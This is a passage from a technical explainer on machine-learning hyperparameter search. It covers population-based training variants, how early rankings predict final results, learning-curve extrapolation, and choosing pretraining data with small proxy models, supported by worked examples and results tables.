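| BipedalWalker | 234 | 223 | 276 |
| LunarLander | 161 | 159 | 235 |
| Hopper | 1,638 | 1,492 | 2,346 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 8,094 | 8,893 | 8,179 |

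With eight members, PB2's lead over PBT on the first two tasks shrank to 5 and 11 percent. The lead was much larger when the search range included many bad values. With a very wide range of batch sizes on BipedalWalker, PB2 scored 203 and PBT scored −12, because PBT's small random changes take a long time to move out of a bad region. But in the billion-step tests by Doulazmi and colleagues, PB2 fell behind random search, as PBT had, since better proposals don't help if the comparisons still favor the wrong members.

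### Comparing members at several speeds

Waiting longer between comparisons makes PBT less short-sighted, but it lets weak members train longer and leaves fewer chances to adjust the settings. The best interval depends on the task. Of the intervals Doulazmi and colleagues tried, 50 million steps worked best for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah, another running task.

Their method, MF-PBT, uses several intervals at once. It divides 32 members into four groups of eight, which make comparisons every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. Weak members can also copy from other groups. A member of a fast group takes both weights and settings from a better member of a slower group. In the other direction, it takes only the weights, so a learning rate that fell too early in a fast group can't spread to a slow one. The scores after a billion steps were:

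| Task | Random search | PBT | MF-PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

Splitting a population this way requires many members. IPBT, an iterated version of population-based training from Chebykin and colleagues, instead keeps one population of eight. It first compares members after every 1 percent of training. When progress stalls, it restarts and doubles the interval between comparisons. At each restart, half of the members get new random weights, and the others keep theirs, shrunk to a fifth of their size and mixed with noise.

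On eight image and robot tasks, IPBT clearly outperformed five earlier versions of PBT whose intervals had not been tuned. When Chebykin and colleagues then let each earlier version use the best of four intervals for each task, which took four times as much computing, only BG-PBT matched IPBT. FIRE PBT came last in both comparisons, probably because a population of eight is too small to divide into groups.

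### How many workers PBT needs

Jaderberg and colleagues found that 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains, with smaller benefits beyond that. PBT did worse than random search on two of the four Atari games with ten members, but better on all four with 20. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) puts the number at 64 or more for the original method, but as few as four for PB2.

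Each member needs a worker throughout training, so a population of 40 uses as much machine time as 40 full runs. With only ten workers, the members take turns and the search takes about four times as long. One ImageNet run in the FIRE PBT experiments took about four days on one core of a Google AI chip, and a 50-member search took 200 core-days.

Population-based training (PBT) makes many sequential decisions in the time of one full run. If it compares members after every 1 percent of training, the final model can depend on about 100 rounds of results. Ordinary model-guided search would need a new trial for each such decision. Part of the time saving is lost if the team wants a reusable schedule, because testing the schedule on a fresh model takes another full run.

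### Use in 2025 and 2026

PBT remains most common in reinforcement learning. Doulazmi and colleagues describe it as popular there and cite a 2025 project on learning simulated driving through self-play. Ray includes PB2 and a tool for replaying PBT schedules.

Xu and colleagues report that PBT has rarely been used in the later training of language models, where a model learns from automatically checked answers. In November 2026, they published one of the first systematic tests. They trained eight copies of a 4-billion-weight model on logic puzzles, using four Nvidia B200 chips per copy for 66 hours, or about 2,100 chip-hours in total. The copies train at different speeds, so their method compares them after equal training time. It replaces a copy only when that copy is far behind, because small validation sets make the scores noisy.

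The benefit of population-based training depended heavily on the starting settings. Eight independent runs averaged 40.9 percent accuracy when started from deliberately poor but plausible settings, while the population reached 76.4 percent. With well-tuned starting settings, the independent runs averaged 75.4 percent and the population averaged 77.6 percent.

On a second set of tasks, Xu and colleagues combined the population's final settings into one configuration and trained fresh models with it. The fresh models did better than models trained with the original settings but worse than the population, so part of the gain came from copying weights.

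A team that needs only one model would keep the best member of the population. On the puzzles with well-tuned settings, the member with the best validation score reached 78.1 percent on the test, compared with 78.0 percent for the best independent run. Xu and colleagues report larger average gains on their other tasks, but on the puzzles PBT mainly protected against bad starting settings.

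## How well an unfinished run predicts the finished one

Every early-stopping method ranks configurations part-way through training and relies on the final ranking being similar. Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023) write in *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* that methods based on successive halving assume a dropped configuration's loss curve would not later have crossed the curves of those that stayed. But loss curves do cross, for several known reasons, and some of these crossings are predictable.

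### Rank correlation and a lost winner

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings of the same configurations agree. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of configurations and dᵢ is the difference between configuration i's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

Suppose four configurations would have these losses if all of them trained for eight epochs:

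| Configuration | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.80 | 2.60 | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| B | 3.40 | 2.80 | 2.50 | 2.35 |
| C | 2.90 | 2.70 | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| D | 3.20 | 2.90 | 2.75 | 2.68 |

If successive halving with η = 2 first compares the runs after two epochs, it keeps A and C, then only A, which finishes with a loss of 2.45. It drops B, which would have caught up with A at four epochs and finished at 2.35. After one epoch, the rank correlation between the runs' current order and their final order is −0.2, and after two it is 0.4.

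A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the winner survives. If 100 configurations are already in their final order, except that the eventual best is in 51st place, the correlation is 0.985, but keeping only the top 50 eliminates the winner. A low correlation can also be harmless if the ranking errors are all among configurations that nobody would choose.

### Why the order changes

Some settings slow training at first and help later. A penalty on large weights restricts the network from the first step, but much of its benefit comes later, when a network without the penalty would start memorising its training examples. Weight decay, which similarly shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can make early results misleading even when memorising is not the problem. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), changing only the weight decay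 made a language model's loss fall faster at first but level off too high.

Early comparisons can also underrate large networks. If runs are compared after equal machine time, a large network will have completed fewer steps than a small one at the first comparison. Deeper networks may also learn more slowly per step.

Losses partway through training can be a poor guide to the best length of warmup, the period at the start when the learning rate rises gradually from zero. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) compared language models trained with warmups of different lengths. For a model with 60 million weights and a high peak learning rate, the best warmup was 768 steps judged by losses at step 8,000, but 30,000 steps judged by losses at step 128,000. Choosing by the earlier losses would have made the warmup about 40 times too short.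 The paper explains this with a simple model in which a high learning rate overshoots in the steepest directions and removes error there only slowly. The lower rates during warmup remove that error faster but delay progress in the other directions, and the delay matters less as training continues.

Random variation between runs also changes the order. Lourie, He and Cho measured a spread of about 0.12 percentage points between identical image-network runs. With that much spread, single runs of two configurations that truly differ by 0.1 points will be in the wrong order about 28 percent of the time. Finished runs vary this way too, so even a perfect early measurement could not match the final ranking exactly.

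### Short-horizon bias

Comparing runs after only a few steps favours learning rates that are too low for a long run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, named this effect short-horizon bias. It also explains why population-based training tends to lower the learning rate too soon.

They derived it from a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Let h be the curvature in one direction, a the learning rate and e the expected excess loss from that direction. With the amount of noise they chose, and without momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over to the next), one training step changes e to

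(1 − ah)² e + ½a²h².

The first term is the error left from before, and the second is new error from the random choice of training examples. A high learning rate removes old error quickly in flat directions, where h is small, but keeps adding new error in steep ones.

Take one steep direction with h = 1 and a starting excess loss of 0.5, and one flat direction with h = 0.01 and a starting excess loss of 1. The total excess loss is then:

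| Learning rate | Step 20 | Step 100 | Step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 1 throughout | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 1 for 100 steps, then 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

At step 20, the run with the low learning rate is ahead because it has almost reached the minimum along the steep direction. But it has hardly moved along the flat one, and the run with the high learning rate overtakes it at about step 40. The high-rate run's full advantage appears only when the learning rate drops and the noise in the steep direction disappears. A search that compared these runs at step 20 would have stopped the better one.

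Wu and colleagues did the same calculation, including momentum, with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. The schedule that minimised the final loss reached 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for a schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead. Without noise, the one-step schedule did as well as the one that minimised the final loss.

The bias was also large in real networks. Wu and colleagues tuned a small digit classifier's learning-rate schedule to minimize the loss after 100 steps, then trained the classifier with that schedule for 20,000 steps. The final training loss was more than 1,000 times as high as with a schedule tuned for 20,000 steps, though the error rates differed much less.

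### An interrupted long run is not a short run

Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so the rate at any step depends on the planned length. A common choice is cosine decay. If the rate ends at zero, its value at step t of a run planned for T steps is

½ × peak rate × (1 + cos(πt/T)).

At step 10,000, a run planned for 100,000 steps still has 98 percent of its peak learning rate, while a run planned for 10,000 has reached zero. The two models have trained on the same amount of data, but only the second has had the drop in loss that comes with a falling rate. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that language model checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens (pieces of text) into a 160-billion-token run did consistently worse than models from runs planned for those lengths.

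The gap matters for a search because it differs between configurations. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), an optimizer (training algorithm) that tolerates a high learning rate can lead while the rate is high, and another can gain more when the rate falls. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models with up to 1.2 billion weights and found that some of the loss curves crossed several times as the learning rate fell. They advise comparing only final checkpoints.

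A team can instead plan every short run as a complete one, with its own learning rate decay to zero. The team then compares finished models, but it can't simply continue training the best one, because that model's learning rate has already fallen. The best choice can also depend on the length of training. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the optimizer Muon did best with up to four times the standard amount of data for the model's size. At eight times the standard amount, the optimizers Soap and Kron overtook it.

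A third option is to hold the learning rate constant after warmup and branch off a copy with a short decay whenever a comparison is due. The main run continues from the point where the copy split off. Topollai and Choromanska tested how much the decay matters by adding 5,000 decay steps to runs with different warmups. About 91 percent of pairs kept their order, and the best warmup stayed the same in 22 of 30 comparisons. But each comparison used a single peak learning rate, so the test doesn't show whether runs with different learning rates would keep their order, and those are the runs that short-horizon bias is expected to affect most. The decay also lengthens short runs proportionally more, adding over 60 percent to a run of 8,000 steps but 4 percent to one of 128,000.

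### How early rankings settle

Very short runs identify good configurations surprisingly often. Egelé and colleagues drew 200 random configurations of a small network, trained each for one epoch, and then trained the best three for 100 epochs. This took 500 epochs and gave a final test error similar to that from training all 200 in full, which takes 20,000. Successive halving used about 2,000 epochs and did no better. The ranks of the good configurations settled after about five epochs, while those of the bad ones kept changing until the end. Egelé and colleagues report similar results on four collections of tuning tasks.

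Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) followed up with *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, which tested every fixed stopping point from 1 to 100 epochs on 17 data sets. On 16 of them, choosing the number of epochs in advance gave a better range of trade-offs between the amount of training and final error than successive halving or curve prediction. One epoch was significantly worse than longer training on a few data sets.

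Part of the explanation is that many configurations were hopeless. The search ranges for the classification tasks included learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, and on three of these tasks about 80 percent of the configurations did worse than always giving the same answer. One epoch is enough to remove such failures, but it is a much weaker test when every candidate is reasonable, as in a search around settings that already work. The follow-up also used only small, fully connected networks, and Egelé and colleagues called for harder benchmarks.

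Unfinished runs predict finished ones less reliably on larger image tasks, as the PASHA experiments on ImageNet and the network-design search by Klein and colleagues showed. An epoch also contains far more training steps on a large data set than on a small one.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* reports that, for language models trained on preference data, some rankings kept fluctuating after they had become informative, so no single stopping point suited every case. Even at the end of training, validation loss predicted benchmark performance poorly. At every size of the Qwen3 models tested, the configuration with the lowest loss was far from the best on a combined benchmark score.

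### Predicting the rest of the curve

Learning-curve extrapolation compares predicted final losses instead of current ones. In the example with four configurations, each curve has the form c + b/t, where t is the number of epochs. B's losses of 3.40 and 2.80 after one and two epochs give c = 2.2 and b = 1.2, which predicts a loss of 2.35 at eight epochs. The same calculation predicts 2.45 for A, so the search would keep B.

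Extrapolation also magnifies errors. If random variation had raised B's second measurement by only 0.06, B's predicted loss would have been 2.46, and the search would have ranked A higher. A useful method therefore has to estimate how uncertain its predictions are.

In 2015 Domhan and colleagues published an influential method of this kind. According to Egele and colleagues, it combines several standard curve shapes and samples many plausible continuations of each run. A search can then stop a run when most of those continuations end with a higher loss than the best so far.

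Egele and colleagues' more stable version used about a tenth of the epochs of full training but sometimes chose a slightly worse configuration. Requiring 95 percent certainty instead of 50 percent before stopping a run hardly changed the number of epochs, which suggests that the predictions were overconfident. On several data sets, one-epoch selection needed only half as much training as their version, with little or no loss of accuracy.

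Predictions can be better when the shape of the curve comes from earlier runs. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the loss curves of models of different sizes nearly coincide after rescaling. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this to tune large language models. They divide a small model's loss curve by its final loss to get a shape, then fit the large model's partial curve to it. For example, if the small model's loss at 30 percent of training was 1.10 times its final value, a large run with a loss of 2.75 at that point should end near 2.50. A run with another setting that has a loss of 2.70 but a flatter shape, with a factor of 1.06, should end near 2.55, so the first setting is the better choice even though its loss is higher at 30 percent.

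In a search for the best weight decay for a model with 1.7 billion weights, the predictions identified a nearly optimal value after 30 percent of training, while choosing the run with the lowest loss at that point did not. For a model with 3.3 billion weights, the predictions did so after only 10 percent of training.

Bergsma and colleagues also found a way to prevent some crossings. The shape of a curve depends on the schedule, the amount of data per weight and a quantity they call the timescale:

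τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total data).

If a team doubles the batch size but not weight decay, τ doubles and the curves cross. Doubling both keeps τ the same. In the batch-size search, the curves kept their order when τ was held constant this way, so the team could have stopped after a quarter of the training. Above a certain batch size, the best τ changes and weight decay may need tuning again.

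### Freezing and thawing runs

Freeze-thaw search, which Swersky and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses predicted curves to decide which run to train next. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, describe the procedure:

1. Predict how every configuration's curve will continue, using all the partial curves so far.
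2. Choose the configuration with the highest expected improvement and train it for one more epoch.
3. Add the new result, pause the run and return to step 1.

A paused run can resume whenever its prospects improve. In the earlier example, B was behind when it stopped, but it could resume after A's curve had flattened.

Lee and colleagues add a rule for ending the search, based on how much accuracy each extra epoch must add. If a user considers the full budget of 300 epochs worth 20 percentage points of accuracy, 30 more epochs are worthwhile only if they add at least 2 points. The search stops when the predicted chance of such a gain is low.

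Early freeze-thaw methods had to refit their model during each search. Many newer ones use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained in advance on artificial learning curves. One of these, FT-PFN (2024), predicts from the settings and partial curves together without refitting. *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) presents a version with 1.28 million weights, less than a tenth as many as FT-PFN. Its artificial curves include runs that collapse and sometimes recover. This matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a language model trained on a poor mix of data can get worse with more training, but earlier freeze-thaw methods assumed steady improvement.

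ICICLE and FT-PFN performed about equally well on three collections of tuning tasks, and both beat random search. ASHA came closest to them on one of the collections. On 86 image tasks with 33 hyperparameters, ICICLE fell short of the best available result by an average of 10.3 percent of the range between the worst and best results. Quick-Tune, which had learned from related tasks beforehand, fell short by 13.3 percent.

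These tests measure savings in machine time, because each search trained one configuration at a time and used the result before choosing the next. On the three collections, that meant 1,000 successive decisions. Freeze-thaw search can also run several trials at once, but it then loses information as other model-guided searches do.

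## Choosing training data with small models

Early stopping still requires training every candidate at full size for a while. For large language models, that often takes too much compute, so developers compare the options on much smaller models. In particular, they use small models to decide which sources of training text to use, how strictly to filter them and how to mix them.

### What a proxy run has to show

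A team uses a proxy run, with a smaller model or less training, to predict the result of a more expensive run. Suppose that adding mathematical text lowers the loss of a model with 100 million weights by 0.05. The team may claim only that the text will lower a large model's loss too, or it may claim that it can use the results on small models to calculate by how much. Predicting the sign of the effect is enough for choosing between two corpora (collections of training text).

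König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change a on an outcome y, under a training recipe ψ, as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

which is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. A proxy run measures this effect for a scaled-down recipe, while the team wants to know it for the full one. König and colleagues use four kinds of validity from the social sciences to describe what can go wrong.

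Statistical validity means there are enough runs to distinguish the effect from chance. Internal validity means the change caused the effect, which is easy to ensure if the runs differ in nothing else. External validity means the effect carries over to the training recipe the team cares about. Construct validity means the experiment changes and measures what it is supposed to. For example, researchers who want to know how much private text a model memorises often train a finished model on that text several times. Models memorise such text better than text seen once, early in training, so the experiment overstates the privacy risk.

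Small models take little compute to train repeatedly under controlled conditions, which addresses statistical and internal validity. Their weakness is external validity, which more small runs can't fix. Suppose corpus A's lead over corpus B is 0.08 at 50 million weights, 0.06 at 100 million and 0.045 at 200 million. If the lead shrinks by a quarter with every doubling, A will still be ahead by 0.019 at 1.6 billion weights. If it shrinks by 0.02 with every doubling, B will be ahead by 0.02. At 200 million weights, the largest size tested, the two rules differ by only 0.005, which random variation between runs could easily hide.

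König and colleagues point out that only larger runs can settle the matter. They cite DeepSeek's developers, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-weight model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the computation, but also several reports that formulas for such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. A team comparing corpora changes that mix.

### Twenty-five corpora at fourteen sizes

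To measure how often small models pick the right data, researchers have to train the large models as well. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 corpora in *DataDecide*. The corpora were well-known collections of web text and variants of them with stricter filters, fewer duplicates, no computer code or different mixes. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random seeds per size. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips. The full runs used 100 tokens per weight, so the largest models trained on 100 billion tokens. At the smaller sizes, the second and third seeds could stop early to save computation.

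The better of two corpora was the one whose 1-billion-weight models had the higher accuracy, averaged over three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that a small model ranks in the same order as the large model. If three corpora score 40, 42 and 45 percent on the large model and 30, 33 and 32 percent on the small one, the small model ranks two of the three pairs correctly, so its decision accuracy is 67 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent on average.

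Ranking the corpora by the benchmark scores of models with 150 million weights gave a decision accuracy of about 80 percent, meaning that roughly 240 of the 300 pairs were ordered correctly. Each small run needs about 2 percent of the computation of a target run, so testing all 25 corpora takes about half as much computation as training one target model.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes. Their standard version uses two formulas, fitted separately for each corpus:

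L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Extrapolation uses two equations. The first predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from the amount of computation C, and the second converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Extrapolation may have an advantage over ranking corpora at one model size, because it can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. But none of the eight extrapolation methods made better decisions than ranking at one size for the same computation. The standard version missed the large models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and an error that large can easily reverse the order of two corpora with similar results. One version with more adjustable numbers missed by 65 points.

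The single-size ranking probably did well because few corpora truly change rank between 150 million and 1 billion weights. The measured trends often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues could not easily separate real crossings from noise. On most benchmarks, the scores of identical 1-billion-weight runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so even the target ranking is slightly uncertain.

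### Ten choices at 80 percent

Suppose a team makes ten independent choices, each between two options and each with an 80 percent chance of being right. On average it gets eight right, but the chance of getting all ten right is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. To have an even chance of getting all ten right, the team would need about a 93 percent chance of being right on each choice.

If every right choice improves the model equally, the team still gets 80 percent of the available improvement, compared with 50 percent from choosing at random. The actual figure is probably higher, because noise mostly reverses the ranking of options that are nearly equal, and those mistakes lose little of the improvement. But the choices may not be independent. For example, if results from small models understate the benefit of computer code, every choice that involves code may be wrong in the same direction.

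### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

Small models predict better when researchers look at the probabilities the models assign to answers, not only at which answer is most likely. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10 percent and a wrong one 30 percent, and better training data raises the correct answer to 20 percent. The wrong answer is still more likely, so the model's accuracy doesn't change, but the average probability of correct answers shows the improvement.

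With such scores, Magnusson and colleagues reached a decision accuracy above 80 percent on five benchmarks, using just 0.01 percent of the target's computation, about enough to train a model with 10 million weights. The five included two programming tests on which the small models' accuracy had predicted almost nothing. On two mathematics tests, decisions stayed close to chance with either kind of score. For models near the target size, ordinary accuracy usually predicted at least as well as probabilities.

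A benchmark is useful for these decisions if the differences between corpora are large compared with the noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of scores over one run's last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure did so alone. Averaging scores over several checkpoints improved predictions, and so did dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark.

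Another approach measures how well a small model predicts the text of a good solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct next step when given the earlier ones. The rBridge method, from Koh, Suk and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), uses solutions written by a leading model and gives more weight to the tokens to which that model assigned high probability. On two benchmarks, rBridge matched the decision accuracy of earlier scores with 100 to 700 times less computation.

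Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, went further, reaching a decision accuracy above 85 percent on the same 25 corpora with small models that used about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. Their score counts how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely guesses, and gives common tokens more weight. But they picked this score from 80 candidates after seeing the results, so a team that had to choose one in advance would probably do less well. They also had no comparable set of models for testing data choices on hard reasoning problems.

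### Tests on other data and larger models

Comparing losses instead of benchmark accuracy also gives encouraging results. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten data sets and measured their losses on six kinds of test text. The losses of models with 57 million weights generally correlated highly with those of the 760-million-weight reference models, which needed 175 times as much computation. The correlation was high even on some tests where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing.

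The correlation weakened for the smallest models, which had 40 million weights and used 1/370 as much computation as the large ones. Their results still correlated well with those of the large models on four of the six tests, but not on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions. Six of the ten training sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia. Such sources probably differ a lot, so comparing them may have been easier than choosing between two filters for the same web pages.

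All these targets are small by current standards. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, for example, describes a model with 80 billion weights. For larger models, the evidence consists of a few separate comparisons:

- *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that selected data beat random data by 9.0 points on one benchmark at 1.2 billion weights, and by 8.4 points at 7 billion.
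- *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares data for the further training of finished models. The rankings at 1.5 and 7 billion weights had a Spearman correlation of 0.82.
- Koh and colleagues used rBridge scores from a 1-billion-weight model to predict the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion weights on six reasoning benchmarks. The average error was about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

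The last result is less relevant to choosing data than it looks, because the models all trained on the same corpus. The test compared them after different amounts of training, from 250 billion to 3,750 billion tokens. Both the small and the large model improve over that range, which makes a close relationship between them easier to find. Koh and colleagues tried a second corpus only with a 7-billion-weight target. None of the three tests ranks many corpora at a large model size, so they don't show whether the 80 percent figure would fall at that size, or by how much.

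### When the learning rate changes the ranking

In the DataDecide experiments, all models of one size used the same learning rate and batch size, whatever the corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this apparently fair rule gives the wrong comparison, because developers tune the settings of a large model for the data they have chosen. The corpus they want is the one that does best with its own best settings:

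D* = the D that minimises (min over λ of f(D, λ)),

where f is the large model's validation loss, D the corpus and λ the settings.

A small change in learning rate can change which dataset looks better. Wang and colleagues trained models with 125 million weights on a popular web corpus and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original gave lower loss and higher benchmark accuracy at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at a slightly higher rate.

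They explain the reversal with a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the validation loss changes by approximately

−η (g_val · g) + ½η² gᵀHg.

Here g is the slope of the training loss, g_val is the slope of the validation loss, and H describes how the validation loss curves. The first term measures how well the training data moves the weights in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The second is the increase in loss from overshooting, which grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose g_val · g is 1.0 for corpus A and 0.8 for corpus B, while gᵀHg is 40 for A and 10 for B. At a learning rate of 0.001, A lowers the validation loss more than B does (0.00098 versus 0.00080), but at 0.02, B lowers it more (0.014 versus 0.012).

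Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first part dominates. The single-step formula explains why rankings become stable at such rates, but not why the stable ranking is the right one. In the example, B would win if each corpus were used with its own best learning rate, yet A wins at the low rate. The support for the remedy therefore comes mainly from experiments, along with a proof for a much simpler type of model.

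Wang and colleagues compared 23 corpora in those experiments, using more than 20,000 training runs, and tuned the larger models separately for each corpus. With standard learning rates, the small models' rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with those of the tuned larger models. With very low rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model. A team that tested corpora at standard rates and kept only the top few could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than necessary.

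The largest target models again had about 1 billion weights, and no run used any text more than once. The remedy also applies only to comparing data. It can't be used to compare learning rates, and setting the rate for each model size is a separate problem.

### Repeating scarce data

The best choice of training data sometimes changes with model size in a regular way. Good text on a specialised subject is often scarce, so developers repeat it during training. More repetition helps at first, but the model eventually memorises the text and does worse on new examples. Wang and Kanamori (2026) found in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* that this decline begins after fewer repetitions in larger models.

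In one experiment, researchers repeated 100 million tokens of mathematical and scientific text, which made up 80 percent of the training data however many times it was repeated. Sixteen repetitions were better than eight for a model with 50 million weights, but eight were better at 80 million. At 520 million weights, eight repetitions gave a loss about 0.5 lower than sixteen with half the training, so the 50-million-weight model would have been a poor guide to how many times to repeat the text.

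To address this, they train models with 35, 50 and 80 million weights and measure how far the loss for each number of repetitions is above the best result at that size. They extend a straight line through these gaps against the logarithm of model size, and train the large model with the three most promising numbers. On medical and legal text, these three always included the best of the seven numbers in the original test, at both 200 and 520 million weights. Keeping the three best numbers from the 80-million-weight models instead gave worse results at 520 million.

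With the small runs included, the method would need about 66 percent less computation than testing all seven numbers at 520 million weights. The method relies on the small models showing the trend, so it can't catch a change that begins only at larger sizes.

### Why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss

Validation loss averages over a huge number of tokens, and the loss on each one can improve slightly. A benchmark usually counts only whether an answer is right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, all of which have to be correct, and a model gets each step right with the same probability. Raising that probability from 80 to 90 percent raises the chance of solving the problem from about 1 percent to 12 percent, and raising it to 95 percent brings the chance to 36 percent. The model's accuracy on each step improves steadily, but the smaller models would all score near zero on the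 benchmark.

Accuracy on hard problems can even mislead about whether more training helps. Koh and colleagues found that a 1-billion-weight model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, tended to fall with more training, while larger models improved steadily.

Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that the model's developers first chose a batch size by the loss on text held back from the training corpus. They then trained a model with half that batch size for 2 trillion tokens and compared it with the original choice. The smaller batch did better on ten benchmarks and worse on one, with no clear difference on the other 48. The developers switched to other validation texts, whose rankings agreed with the benchmark ranking 87 percent of the time for selected web pages, 93 percent for benchmark material and 94 percent for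 selected code. The last figure is probably too high, because they had picked the code partly for its agreement with programming benchmarks.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 benchmarks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had related benchmark scores to validation loss. Only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to fit the expected formula. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

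The measured trend also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, rose and fell in the 2024 study but improved smoothly in the DataDecide models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the 2024 study but not in the DataDecide models, because their losses covered too narrow a range. The 39 percent figure therefore applies to one set of experiments, and some of the failures might disappear with a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the validation text could reverse which of two training corpora seemed to give better benchmark scores at the same loss.

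*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite. Benchmark results from many runs fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. But those runs differed in how often they repeated or paraphrased their data, whereas the reversals Lourie and colleagues found came from comparing different corpora.

### Predicting a 13-billion-weight model

Model ladders are the best evidence that benchmark scores can be predictable. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models to predict the scores of two large ones trained on the same data mix. They used four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion weights, and trained each size on four amounts of data. Training all 16 took about 1 percent of the computation used for the two large models, which had 7 and 13 billion weights and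 were trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens.

The method has the same two steps as the DataDecide extrapolations, but it treats the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D separately:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

An S-shaped curve again turns the predicted loss on correct answers into accuracy. For the 13-billion-weight model, the results were:

| Benchmark | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error in points |
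|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 51.3% | 51.6% | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9% | 61.6% | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (finishing short descriptions) | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9% | 48.6% | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2% | 87.2% | 10.0 |
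| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7% | 63.8% | 11.1 |

Four predictions were within about 2 points, across a tenfold gap in model size and a much larger gap in computation. Bhagia and colleagues excluded two more benchmarks from the same suite because the small models' scores on them did not rise steadily. If those count as failures, the method worked well on four of ten benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues found a similar share, although the two studies define success differently.

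Part of the error comes from noise in the target score, which limits how closely any method can reliably predict it. Across 30 benchmarks, Heineman and colleagues found larger prediction errors where the 13-billion-weight model's scores varied more between its last checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.65.

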